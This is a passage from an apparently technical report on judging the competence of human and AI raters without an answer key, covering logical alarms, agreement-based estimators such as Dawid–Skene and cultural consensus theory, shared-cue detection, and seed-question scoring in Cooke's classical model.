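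*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) applies its alarm to real data. Three AI judges marked another model's 281 answers to arithmetic problems as correct or incorrect. Mistral Large marked only 27 as incorrect, so it could have caught more than half of the wrong answers only if there were at most 53. GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 as correct, so it could have recognised more than half of the right answers only if there were at most 93. These limits add up to 146, but there were 281 answers, so either Mistral Large missed at least half of the wrong answers or GPT-4 Turbo failed to recognise at least half of the right ones.

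The answer key confirms that the alarm was right. Mistral Large caught 26 of the 237 wrong answers, and GPT-4 Turbo recognised 21 of the 44 right ones, so each judge was right less than half the time on one label. The third judge, Claude Haiku, met the standard on both labels. The alarm did not go off when Mistral Large was paired with Claude Haiku, so an organiser with only those two judges would not have been warned that one of them was very poor.

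Whether the alarm goes off also depends on the standard the organiser sets. If each judge had only needed to be right on more than half of all the answers, no pair would have set it off, even though Mistral Large was right on just 25%. GPT-4 Turbo was right on 83% overall, but a judge that marked every answer incorrect would have been right on 84%. Checking each label separately would expose such a judge. However, NTQR's *Formal Verification of Unsupervised Evaluations* recommends an overall grade when labels have no fixed meaning from one question to the next, as with the letters in a multiple-choice exam.

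For judges who must all be right on at least a share *s* of the items with each label, there is a shortcut through the list of possible keys. If *Q* items truly have a given label, every judge must have used that label at least *sQ* times. So *sQ* cannot exceed *m*, the smallest number of times that any judge used it. Adding this up over all the labels gives

s ≤ (m₁ + m₂ + …)/n

Apart from rounding, a suitable key exists whenever this condition holds. In the ten-item example, the limit is (2 + 2)/10, or 40%. For Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo, it is (27 + 47)/281, or about 26%.

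### An alarm that should not go off

The same arithmetic contradicts the main example in Corrada-Emmanuel's 2025 paper. The example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a judge decides whether model a or model b gave the better reply, or whether they tied. The two judges are GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's creators, whose votes count as one set of grades. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that an alarm would go off for any required accuracy above 46%. If so, no possible answer key would make both judges more than 50% accurate on all three labels.

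Such keys do exist. One is GPT-4's own set of grades, which contains 4 a's, 18 b's and 3 ties. GPT-4 is then right every time. The creators gave 5 a's, 10 b's and 10 ties, so they could have been right on 4 of 4, 10 of 18 and 3 of 3, all above half. A key with 6 a's, 15 b's and 4 ties does better still:

| | Model a | Model b | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's grades | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Creators' grades | 5 | 10 | 10 |
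| Possible answer key | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Most GPT-4 could have right | 4 of 6 | 15 of 15 | 3 of 4 |
| Most the creators could have right | 5 of 6 | 10 of 15 | 4 of 4 |

Each judge can reach all three of its maximums at once, because its remaining grades exactly fill the remaining places in the key. Both judges can therefore be right on at least two-thirds of the items under every label, so an alarm set at 50% should not go off. The shortcut gives a limit of (4 + 10 + 3)/25, or 68%, but the limit falls to two-thirds because the number of items must be whole.

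GPT-4 may still have judged badly. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that it was right on only about 14% of the comparisons that a separate group of human experts called ties, but the organiser needs the experts' grades to discover that. The mistake in the example does not undermine the method, since the alarm on the arithmetic problems still holds when checked by hand.

This standard is also difficult to use here because "model a" and "model b" only record which reply came first. Swapping the order of some pairs would change the counts, and possibly the alarm, without changing anyone's opinion of any reply.

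The alarm also ignores which items received which label. Two judges could each mark half of the answers correct and disagree on every one, yet their counts would be compatible. The paper's appendix gives equations for pairs of judges that use item-by-item answers. This extra detail can only rule out more possibilities, so an alarm based on counts alone remains valid. Even item-by-item answers cannot rule out an answer key identical to one judge's answers.

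Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues acknowledge that the alarm detects nothing when all the judges fail in the same way. They recommend using enough judges that a few failing is more likely than all failing at once. That is sensible for machines that break down independently, but an organiser who suspects that nobody in the pool knows the subject has no reason to expect only a few judges to fail.

Corrada-Emmanuel also suggests applying the method to the human experts who supply answer keys. MT-Bench's experts agree with one another about 80% of the time. By the disagreement bound, two experts who disagree on 20% of items can be at most 90% accurate on average. Reporting that ceiling beside the agreement rate would help readers, who may otherwise wrongly infer from 80% agreement that the experts are at least 80% accurate.

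### Questions that constrain each other

An organiser can rule out some answer keys without knowing any answers by asking logically connected questions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true. A model that accepts both has therefore made an error, and two models that each accept both have accepted the same false claim.

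The votes usually can't rule out that a given rater got everything right. The exception is a rater who is given pairs of opposite claims and accepts both claims in every pair. That rater is right on exactly half of them, whatever the truth is. If everyone in the pool does this, the organiser has proved that nobody did better than guessing on those claims. The proof also depends on knowing that the claims in each pair are opposites, which the votes don't show.

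The check misses errors when raters are consistently wrong. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of these, both also accept the true claim, so the organiser can count six shared errors. In the other four, both reject the true claim, and their answers look like correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the number of shared contradictions is the highest minimum anyone can guarantee for shared errors without knowing the right answers.

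In a test on 15 models and five datasets, shared contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers, after correcting for the models' general tendency to say yes. The check therefore finds a substantial share of these errors, but it works worst on raters who have learned to be consistent. Training a model to give opposite answers to opposite claims removes the contradictions, but the model may still choose the wrong claim each time.

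### What the organiser has to add

When questions are unconnected, the votes give too few equations to determine the raters' error rates. With three raters, an organiser can observe four agreement rates, one for each pair and one for all three together. Platanios and colleagues relate these through four equations to seven unknown error rates, which cover each rater alone, each pair erring together and all three erring together. Asking more questions only makes the estimates of the four agreement rates more precise. Adding a fourth rater still leaves too few equations, with 11 for 15 unknowns.

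When the votes alone don't show how accurate the raters are, the organiser can assume that they err independently. Only the three raters' error rates are then unknown, and the organiser can solve for them by also assuming that the raters do better than chance. The organiser can instead get the right answers to some questions from outside the pool and use those questions to test the raters. A third option is to ask the raters for more than a vote, such as how they think the others will answer or whether they know the answer themselves.

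## Estimating competence from patterns of agreement

Two raters who both tend to be right will agree more often than two who guess. If their errors are independent, an organiser can estimate each rater's accuracy from the rates of agreement, without an answer key. Statisticians, anthropologists and crowdsourcing researchers have built methods on this idea, and the estimates can be very accurate when the raters have some knowledge between them. But when raters agree because they share a cue, these methods overestimate their competence.

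### Three raters and no answer key

Take a set of yes/no questions on which "yes" is right half the time, and code the answers as +1 and −1. A rater who is right with probability *p*, whichever answer is correct, has an *edge* of 2*p* − 1. The edge is 0 for a guesser and 1 for someone who is always right. If two raters' errors are independent given the right answer, the correlation between their answers is the product of their edges:

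r₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Raters who are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time have edges of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The correlation is therefore 0.24 between the first and second raters, 0.12 between the first and third, and 0.08 between the second and third.

An organiser who sees only these correlations can recover the accuracies. Multiplying the first rater's two correlations and dividing by the remaining one makes the other raters' edges cancel:

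0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36

The square of the first rater's edge is 0.36, so the edge is 0.6 and the accuracy is 80%. Dividing 0.24 and 0.12 by 0.6 gives the other two edges, 0.4 and 0.2.

However, −0.6 is also a square root of 0.36, and it gives edges of −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, or accuracies of 20%, 30% and 40%. These fit the votes equally well because reversing the answer key never changes the votes. To choose between the solutions, the organiser has to assume that most raters do better than chance. Under that assumption, raters who are each right 40% of the time, roughly like the non-experts in Carro and colleagues' experiment, will appear to be right 60% of the time.

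The estimates also need a lot of data. A correlation based on *n* items has a standard error of about 1/√n, or 0.03 for 1,000 items. An error of that size could make the smallest correlation 0.05 or 0.11 instead of 0.08, which would change the first rater's estimated accuracy to 88% or 76%, respectively.

### Guessers and cue-followers

If overseers guess independently, their answers are uncorrelated apart from noise, and an organiser can test for this. With ten guessers and 100 items, the average correlation over all 45 pairs has a standard error of about 0.015. If all ten overseers were instead right 60% of the time, the average would be about 0.04, which would probably be detectable even though no single pair's correlation would be.

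Correlations can be near zero even when one rater knows the answers. A lone expert's answers don't correlate with those of guessers, because the correlation depends on the product of the two raters' edges over chance, and a guesser's edge is zero. If the errors are independent, the organiser can conclude only that at most one rater knows anything.

A shared cue is more dangerous. Suppose three raters can't judge which of two answers is correct, and the longer answer is correct on exactly half of the items. The raters choose the longer answer 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, and their choices are otherwise independent. Their correlations are again 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. The calculation returns accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%, but all three raters are right half the time.

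The formula requires only that each item have some hidden two-valued property that explains why the raters agree. The organiser has assumed that this property is correctness, but nothing in the formula identifies the right answer.

With four raters, a partial check is possible because there are six correlations and only four unknown edges. If a single property explains all the agreement, the products r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ should be equal apart from noise. The check would catch a pool in which two raters follow the truth and two follow length, but not one in which all four follow length.

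### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

The best-known method of this kind comes from medicine, where clinicians may record different things about the same patient. Walter and Irwig, in a 1988 review of such problems, mention the temptation to assume that the senior clinician is always right, which biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated every observer's error rates without a true record. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the raters:

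1. Start with a provisional answer key, usually the majority vote.
2. Compare each rater with the key. For each possible right answer, estimate how often the rater gives each response.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer to each item, so that accurate raters count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The algorithm keeps a separate error rate for each right answer, so it can distinguish a rater who approves nearly everything from one who makes mistakes in both directions. In the simpler three-rater example, each rater has a single error rate. With an unlimited supply of items, the raters agree with the majority on 82%, 80% and 74% of them. These first estimates of their accuracy are too high because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. The next round lowers the estimates to 78%, 75% and 67%, and after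 many more rounds they settle at 80%, 70% and 60%.

At that point, the first rater's vote multiplies the odds of an answer by 4, the second's by 2.33 and the third's by 1.5. The first rater narrowly outweighs the other two together. When all three agree, the algorithm gives their answer a probability of 93%.

For three coin-flippers, the first estimate of accuracy is 75%, since each sides with the majority that often. The estimate falls to 68% in the next round and eventually approaches 50%, so stopping early would make guessers look competent. With a limited number of items, the algorithm may also fit chance patterns and never reach 50%. Its final estimates for the three cue-followers are 80%, 70% and 60%, the same as for the informed raters. On items where all three cue-followers agree, the algorithm assigns a 93% probability to an answer that is right half the time.

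Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as "slow but sure" in their abstract. Each round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is better than those close to it without being the best overall. Whether this happens depends on the provisional key it starts from. That key is usually the majority vote, which is least trustworthy in the pools that most need checking.

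### Ranking raters from their covariances

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, looked for a better starting point. They measured each rater by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the rater's accuracy on items where "yes" is right and on items where "no" is right. Under the independence assumption, the covariance between two raters' answers is

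q₁₂ = (2π₁ − 1)(2π₂ − 1)(1 − b²)

Here π is balanced accuracy, and *b* is the share of items whose right answer is "yes" minus the share whose right answer is "no". When the two answers are equally common, the formula reduces to the product of edges.

The method puts the covariances into a table with a row and a column for each rater. The diagonal would normally hold each rater's variance, which doesn't follow the product pattern, so the method replaces it with values that do. It then extracts the table's leading eigenvector, the list of numbers whose products best reproduce the table. These numbers are proportional to the raters' edges and serve as weights in a vote. In the three-rater example, they are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1.

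This ranks the raters, but the organiser can't tell how good the best one is without knowing *b*. If 90% of the right answers are "yes", every covariance is 36% as large as it would be in a balanced set. An organiser who wrongly assumed the set was balanced would estimate an accuracy of 68% for someone whose balanced accuracy is 80%.

When the assumptions hold, the ranking can be very good. Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 raters answering 600 questions, with balanced accuracies spread evenly between 30% and 80%. The most accurate rater ranked first in at least 80% of runs and in the top five in more than 99%. The results were as good when a third of the raters belonged to a *cartel*, the paper's term for a group that aims at its own answers instead of the truth.

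The same mathematics applies to a cartel and to raters who follow a shared cue without conspiring. If the cue is unrelated to the truth, the covariance table has two separate patterns, and the leading eigenvector reflects the stronger one. A pattern's strength is the sum of its members' squared edges, with cue-followers' edges measured against the cue.

Ten independent raters who are right 70% of the time have a combined strength of 10 × 0.4², or 1.6. Three raters who pick the longer answer 90% of the time have a combined strength of 3 × 0.8², or 1.92. In a pool of these thirteen, the spectral method would give all the weight to the three who know nothing, so it would be right half the time, while a simple majority vote would be right about 84% of the time.

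Parisi and colleagues also tested the method on 17 real datasets with 33 machine-learning programs as raters. They gave the programs different training data, yet on some datasets many programs still made identical errors. Starting Dawid–Skene from the spectral vote instead of the majority vote avoided some poor results, particularly where the typical program was barely better than chance. Neither starting point lets the organiser discover that every program is guessing, because there is always a leading eigenvector, even when the programs guess independently and their ranking is due to luck.

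### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists lack an answer key for a different reason. When they ask people in a town which diseases are contagious, they want to know what the town believes, and only the people they interview can tell them. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) devised a way to estimate both the shared beliefs and how well each person knows them.

In their model, a person knows the answer to a question with probability *D* and otherwise guesses evenly among *L* options. If two people give matching answers on a share *M* of the questions, the product of their competences is

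D₁D₂ = (LM − 1)/(L − 1)

For yes/no questions, *D* equals the edge, so someone who is right 80% of the time knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest. The model assumes that one answer key applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that each person is equally competent on all the questions.

Unlike the three-rater calculation, the theory comes with a test of its assumptions. If one answer key explains the agreement, a single factor should account for most of the pattern in the table of matches. The first factor's *eigenvalue*, which measures its size, should be several times the second's, and the rest should be small. Everyone should also have a positive loading on the first factor, which means that nobody systematically disagrees with the shared answers.

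Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true/false questions of general knowledge. The first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio that comfortably meets the method's requirement. The competences estimated without the answer key correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the students' actual scores, and the method recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. It got one question wrong, which asked whether the star of *Spartacus* was named Burton. Most students said yes, but the star was Kirk Douglas. With only four of the students, two strong and two weak, the method still got 37 answers right.

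The test can also fail, as it did with one of two sets of answers about 27 diseases that Weller collected in Guatemala. When 24 people classified the diseases as contagious or not, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. When 23 people said which diseases needed cold remedies, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 loadings on the first were negative. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people did not share a set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

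The answers on contagion show that a group can pass the test while sharing a false belief. The method classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence, but 17 of the 24 people said that polio, which is highly contagious, was not contagious. For an anthropologist this is not an error, because the aim was to learn what people in the town believe. But an organiser who uses the method to check whether an AI's medical answer is correct needs more than a record of shared belief.

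A pool of independent guessers would fail the eigenvalue test because no factor would dominate. So would a pool with one expert among guessers, or a pool split into two groups with different answer keys. Raters who all follow the same cue would pass. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) proposes a different measure of how well the model fits people's responses, but it is also based on those responses, so a perfectly shared cue would still look like shared knowledge.

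The theory is also meant for people who know a good deal. Romney and colleagues calculate that nine people who each know 70% of the answers can settle at least 95% of true/false questions with 99% confidence. They warn that the assumptions probably fail if the average correlation between people is much below 0.3. The correlations in the three-rater example average 0.15, though all three raters had some knowledge.

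McCoy and Prelec (2017) point out more generally, in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, that superficial information is often widespread, while a few experts may hold specialised information that supports a different answer. Methods that look for a consensus then produce the superficial answer, as happened with *Spartacus*.

### Similarity to the rest of the pool

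A simpler approach is to rank raters by how often they agree with everyone else. Romney and colleagues describe a study by Boster, who led people through gardens in an Aguaruna community in Peru and asked them to name the varieties of manioc. Those who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked them again. He took this as evidence that agreement reflects knowledge, although someone who always applied the same mistaken rule would also be consistent.

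For yes/no questions and independent errors, it is easy to work out when similarity indicates accuracy. If a rater is right with probability *p* and the others are right with average probability *q*, the rater agrees with them at a rate of

1 − q + p(2q − 1)

A rater's rate of agreement with the others rises with the rater's own accuracy, *p*, only if the others' accuracy, *q*, is above one half. When the others are right 70% of the time, a rater with an accuracy of 80% agrees with them on 62% of items, and a guesser agrees on 50%. When the others are right only 40% of the time, the figures are 44% and 50%, so the accurate rater looks less competent than the guesser. Similarity is therefore useful only for ranking the members of a pool already known to be better than chance.

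### Finding a few experts in a large crowd

Even when some raters are experts, guessers can outnumber them so heavily that the majority vote is wrong. *Hyper Questions* (Li, Baba and Kashima, 2017) addresses this by combining several questions into one. A *hyper question* might consist of five ordinary questions, and two people agree on it only if all five of their answers match. The organiser takes a majority vote on many such sets, splits the winning combinations back into single answers, and takes a second majority vote on those.

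This works because guessers rarely give the same answers to a whole set of questions. Five questions with five options each have 3,125 possible combinations of answers, so the guessers' votes scatter. Experts who are right 80% of the time on each question get all five right about a third of the time, so even a few experts may be enough to make the correct combination the most popular.

Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi (2019), in *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing*, instead link every pair of workers in a network. The less likely it is that chance explains how often two workers agree, the stronger their link. The algorithm repeatedly removes the worker whose links to the remaining workers are weakest. Of the groups left after each removal, it selects the one whose weakest member has the strongest links, called the *expert core*. A variant named Top-2 starts with the last two workers left. Where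 they disagree, it adds workers in order of estimated reliability until two give the same answer.

Kawase and colleagues tested both approaches on six sets of specialist questions that Li and colleagues had put to workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing site. The figures show the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| Subject | Workers | Questions | Best worker | Majority vote | Hyper questions | Vote within expert core | Top-2 |
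|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 50 | 24 | 79 | 63 | 70 | 67 | 75 |
| English | 63 | 30 | 70 | 47 | 54 | 40 | 73 |
| IT | 36 | 25 | 84 | 76 | 83 | 76 | 80 |
| Medicine | 45 | 36 | 92 | 67 | 85 | 97 | 94 |
| Pokémon | 55 | 20 | 100 | 65 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Science | 111 | 20 | 85 | 55 | 61 | 65 | 90 |

Hyper questions and Top-2 beat the majority vote on every subject, sometimes by a wide margin. Top-2 also beat the best individual worker in English, medicine and science, though by only one question in each subject. The expert core was less dependable. In English, a vote among its members was less accurate than a vote among all workers.

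All six crowds contained at least one person who got 70% or more of the questions right, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when nobody is an expert. The algorithm always selects a core, even when there are no experts to find. If 100 people guess independently on 50 five-option questions, the pair that agrees most will typically match on about 21 answers by luck, roughly as many as two experts who are each right about 60% of the time. An organiser would need to compare the highest levels of agreement with those that chance produces in a crowd of that size.

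Kawase and colleagues also prove that the core is very unlikely to contain a non-expert with enough questions. For 20 workers, five options and experts who are right 80% of the time, their formula requires about 22 million questions for 95% certainty. Far fewer can be enough in practice. In simulations with 20 workers and 25 questions, the core included about 80% of the experts on average, even when those experts were right at most 70% of the time.

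The proof assumes that non-experts guess independently and evenly among the options. Both methods need experts to agree with one another more than non-experts do. The bracket workers broke that condition because they formed several consistent but wrong clusters. Hyper questions could even make things worse when people share a misconception, because those who apply the same wrong rule can give identical wrong answers to all five questions, while honest experts slip occasionally and split their votes.

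### Modelling shared cues among AI judges

Recent work on AI judges tries to separate knowledge from shared cues instead of assuming that judges share none. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the judges' scores as the result of quality, other hidden factors that affect many judges, and direct links between particular judges. The method first estimates which judges' scores remain related after accounting for all the other judges' scores. It then splits these relationships into a few direct links and a few broad factors, and must identify which broad factor is quality.

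By default, the version for scores on a scale treats the strongest factor as quality. Zhao and colleagues say that this works when quality is the main shared influence on the judges. In an uninformed pool with a shared cue, the strongest factor is the cue, so the method would mistake the cue for quality. If the organiser doubts the assumption, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of items that humans have rated, or choosing the factor that affects the judges most evenly, though a cue such as length could also affect them all evenly.

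The method did well on real data with panels of 11 to 20 small open models. On six scoring datasets, it had a lower average error than a majority vote, a simple average and two other statistical methods. A second version, designed for categories and preferences, was less predictable. On a dataset of human preferences known as SHP, it was right 70% of the time, compared with 63% for a majority vote, but the first version was right only 54% of the time. On two of the six classification and preference datasets, the first version did better than the second. An organiser without labels would not know which to trust. (Dawid–Skene was less accurate than a majority vote on three of the six.)

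Shin and Sala (2026) prove in *VoirDire* that collecting more scores of the same kind can't, in general, distinguish quality from a nuisance such as length. In their simplest case, each judge's scores combine the two. Quality and length vary independently, have the same bell-shaped distribution, and influence the panel equally strongly. Exchanging or mixing them can then leave the distribution of scores unchanged, so even infinitely many scores would fit both explanations equally well. If one influence is stronger, the organiser can separate the two but still needs a reason to call one of them quality.

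Their remedy is to change an answer's length, formatting or position while trying to preserve its quality, and have the same judges score both versions. Any consistent change in the scores then reflects the altered feature. The method reduces the part of the scores that changes in this way, and gives more weight to combinations of judges that distinguish between items without reacting strongly to the alterations.

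A similar test would identify the cue-followers in the three-rater example. Suppose the organiser pads the shorter answer in each pair until it is the longer one. A rater who follows length 80% of the time would change their choice on 68% of the items. A rater who ignored length and was right 80% of the time would change theirs on about 32%, even if they judged each pair afresh and made new mistakes.

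VoirDire beat every other method on 11 of 12 datasets. Compared with the best alternative for each dataset, it reduced the error on scoring tasks by 7.4% on average and raised accuracy on the others by 2.2 percentage points. Judges whose scores changed more after rewriting also tended to be less accurate, though the strength of this relationship varied. The size of the change therefore gives an organiser some evidence about an individual judge's accuracy without an answer key.

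The rewrites can only reveal cues that they change. Shin and Sala found that practising on one type of cosmetic change often reduced sensitivity to another, so an exact match may be unnecessary. But a misconception about the subject could survive any change of formatting. Judges that ignore every rewrite may also be guessing. It is also hard to guarantee that a rewrite leaves quality unchanged, since cutting an explanation can remove something useful. The method still depends partly on right answers. Shin and Sala generated the rewrites without them, but used a validation set to decide which kinds of rewrite to keep and how strongly to correct the scores.

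## Testing raters on questions with known answers

An organiser who knows the answers to some questions can check competence directly by mixing these *test questions* in with the real ones and counting how many of them each rater gets right. Crowdsourcing companies call them gold questions, and researchers who work with expert panels call them seed questions. Raters should not be able to tell which questions are tests, or they can save their effort for those.

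In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested 475 online workers and an AI rater on 1,918 sentences from AI answers. Other, high-quality human raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The workers were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% of the time by majority vote, and the AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, its accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the workers. The votes alone could not have shown which was more accurate on those sentences.

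### How high to set the pass mark

A guesser gets at least 15 of 20 yes/no questions right about 2% of the time, so 15 is a reasonable pass mark for one rater. But an organiser who tests 50 raters gives luck 50 chances. If all of them guess independently, the probability that at least one reaches 15 is

1 − (1 − 0.0207)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.65

The organiser would then probably find an "expert" with a score of 75% in a pool where nobody knows anything. A higher pass mark prevents this, but it also fails most of the people the organiser is looking for:

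| Pass mark | One guesser passes | At least one of 50 guessers passes | A rater who is right 80% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 2.1% | 65% | 80% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.6% | 26% | 63% |
| 17 of 20 | 0.13% | 6% | 41% |
| 18 of 20 | 0.02% | 1% | 21% |
| 15 of 20, then 15 of 20 new questions | 0.04% | 2% | 65% |

A second round is much more efficient. In a pool of 50 guessers, only about one person has to take it, and that person can be expected to score about 10 out of 20 on the new questions. The second score is also an unbiased estimate of accuracy, whereas the first is too high on average because the organiser selected people who did well on it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their study. They used the same sentences to choose the confidence level below which humans should take over from the AI and to measure the benefit.

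Longer tests help too. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 37, the chance that at least one of 50 guessers passes is again about 2%, and a rater who is right 80% of the time has an 89% chance of passing.

Weak competence is much harder to detect. A rater who is right 60% of the time has only a 13% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 questions right. An organiser needs about 150 questions to have an 80% chance of recognising such a rater and only a 5% chance of passing a guesser. Testing 50 raters takes about 380 questions if the 5% limit applies to the chance that any guesser in the pool passes. A pool in which everyone fails may therefore still be useful, because a majority vote of many such raters can be reliable if their errors are independent.

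The pool's average can provide evidence of knowledge that individual scores do not. Fifty independent guessers who each answer 20 questions would be very unlikely to get as many as 600 of the 1,000 answers right. But if all 50 raters always choose the longer answer, they will all get the same score, and the organiser will learn no more than from one rater. There is then about a 2% chance that all 50 will get at least 15 of the 20 questions right by luck.

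A rater who scored well only because a cue happened to match the right answers will do worse on new questions, unless the cue works on test questions in general. Suppose the organiser tends to write fuller correct answers, so that the longer answer is right on 70% of the test questions. A rater who picks the longer answer 80% of the time will then average 62%, however long the test is. The organiser can prevent this by making the longer answer right exactly half the time, and can do the same for any other known cue.

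### Cooke's classical model

Risk analysts often need numbers that nobody has measured, such as the chance of an eruption or the toxicity of a new substance in humans. They ask several experts and must decide how much to rely on each. Reputation is a poor basis for that decision. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes a review of six expert panels in which experts' rankings of one another correlated with publications and years of experience but not with performance.

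In 1988, Cooke, Mendel and Thijs proposed scoring experts on seed questions, a method that became known as the *classical model*. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), it was a key part of decision-making during the long eruption on Montserrat, and analysts have also used it for public health and aviation safety.

Each expert answers every question with three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These divide the possible values into four ranges, to which the expert has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The *calibration score* measures how well the true answers to the seed questions fit those probabilities. The analyst calculates

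T = 2N Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k)

Here *N* is the number of seed questions, *s_k* is the share of true values that fell in range *k*, and *p_k* is the probability the expert gave that range. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. If the four ranges hold 1, 4, 4 and 1 of ten true values, the score is about 0.83. If they hold 3, 2, 3 and 2, the score is about 0.01, because half the values lie outside the two middle ranges, which should have held 90% of them.

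The *information score* rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes an interval that covers all the experts' values and the true one, with a margin of 10% on each side, and calculates

I = Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k)

where *r_k* is the share of the interval that range *k* takes up. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the interval scores 0. The analyst averages *I* over the seed questions and multiplies it by the calibration score to get the expert's weight. Experts with a calibration score below a cut-off get no weight at all.

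The calibration score does not directly measure knowledge, because people who know little can score well by giving suitably wide ranges, and well-informed people can score badly if their ranges are slightly too narrow. Information scores typically differ between experts by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so someone who is vague but honest about it will usually get more weight than someone who is well informed but overconfident. This is sensible when the aim is to describe uncertainty, but an organiser who wants to know whether anyone can pick the right answer should also check how close the experts' medians were to the true values.

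In a study of the damage invasive species do in the Great Lakes, nine specialists answered 13 seed questions about matters such as commercial fish catches. Their calibration scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. Two of the nine received all the weight, and their combination scored 0.93 on the seed questions, compared with 0.04 for an equal average of all nine.

### When no expert passes

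Low calibration scores are common. Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies with 322 experts and found that only 87 of the experts scored above 0.05. In about a fifth of the studies, no expert did.

The classical model still produces an answer in those studies. It sets its cut-off at the value that gives the weighted combination the best score on the seed questions, so at least one expert always receives weight. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports the results, including those of a study labelled Nebraska, where all the weight went to one of four experts, whose calibration score was 0.03. A simple average of the four experts' assessments scored 0.37.

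A combination can also do well when its members do badly. In another study, the expert with the best overall score had a calibration score that rounds to 0.00, but the performance-weighted combination scored 0.68 and the simple average 0.23. Averaging several overconfident forecasts gives a wider one, which may cover true values that each expert's narrow range misses. Because neither result can be inferred from the other, an organiser should report both how many individuals passed and how the combination did.

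### Does weighting by test scores help?

The performance-weighted combination beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when tested on the same questions used to set the weights. This is weak evidence because the weights were chosen to do well on those questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this criticism of the early validation work, and adds that that work judged the competing methods by the classical model's own formula.

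Colson and Cooke dealt with the first problem by setting the weights on 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. The advantage came from narrower ranges, with information scores about twice as high, while calibration was slightly worse. How much performance weights help therefore depends on how much one values precision, and the comparison still uses the model's own formula. An earlier analysis of other studies avoids that objection by comparing only the medians. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of comparisons.

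Critics who removed one seed question (a question with a known answer) at a time found less benefit from weighting raters by their scores on these questions. Clemen found that such performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in one analysis and none in a larger one.

Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and the coin has landed heads and tails equally often. If the weights depend on how well each expert predicted the tosses, the two experts get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%, which is correct. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the second's weight, so the combined forecast gives the missing tail only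 a 32% chance. If a head is removed instead, the missing head gets only a 32% chance. His objection is sound, though he invented the model and co-wrote the main study supporting it.

Calleo (2026) points out in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that the calibration score assumes independent seed questions, but analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. One unexpected event can then push many true values into the same range. In simulations with 100 closely related questions, 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, instead of the expected 5%. Some of the low scores in the 33 studies may have the same cause.

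Adding more questions of the same kind helps little. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three real studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them carries no more information than about 15 independent questions. Correlation between judges reduces the effective number of votes in a similar way. With only one set of true values, we also can't fully separate an expert's bias from a surprise that affected all the questions. Yes/no tests have the same limits, since 20 questions that all test for one misconception are little better than one.

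### JuryProbe

Known answers also let an organiser count how often raters make the same mistake, which the votes alone generally do not reveal.

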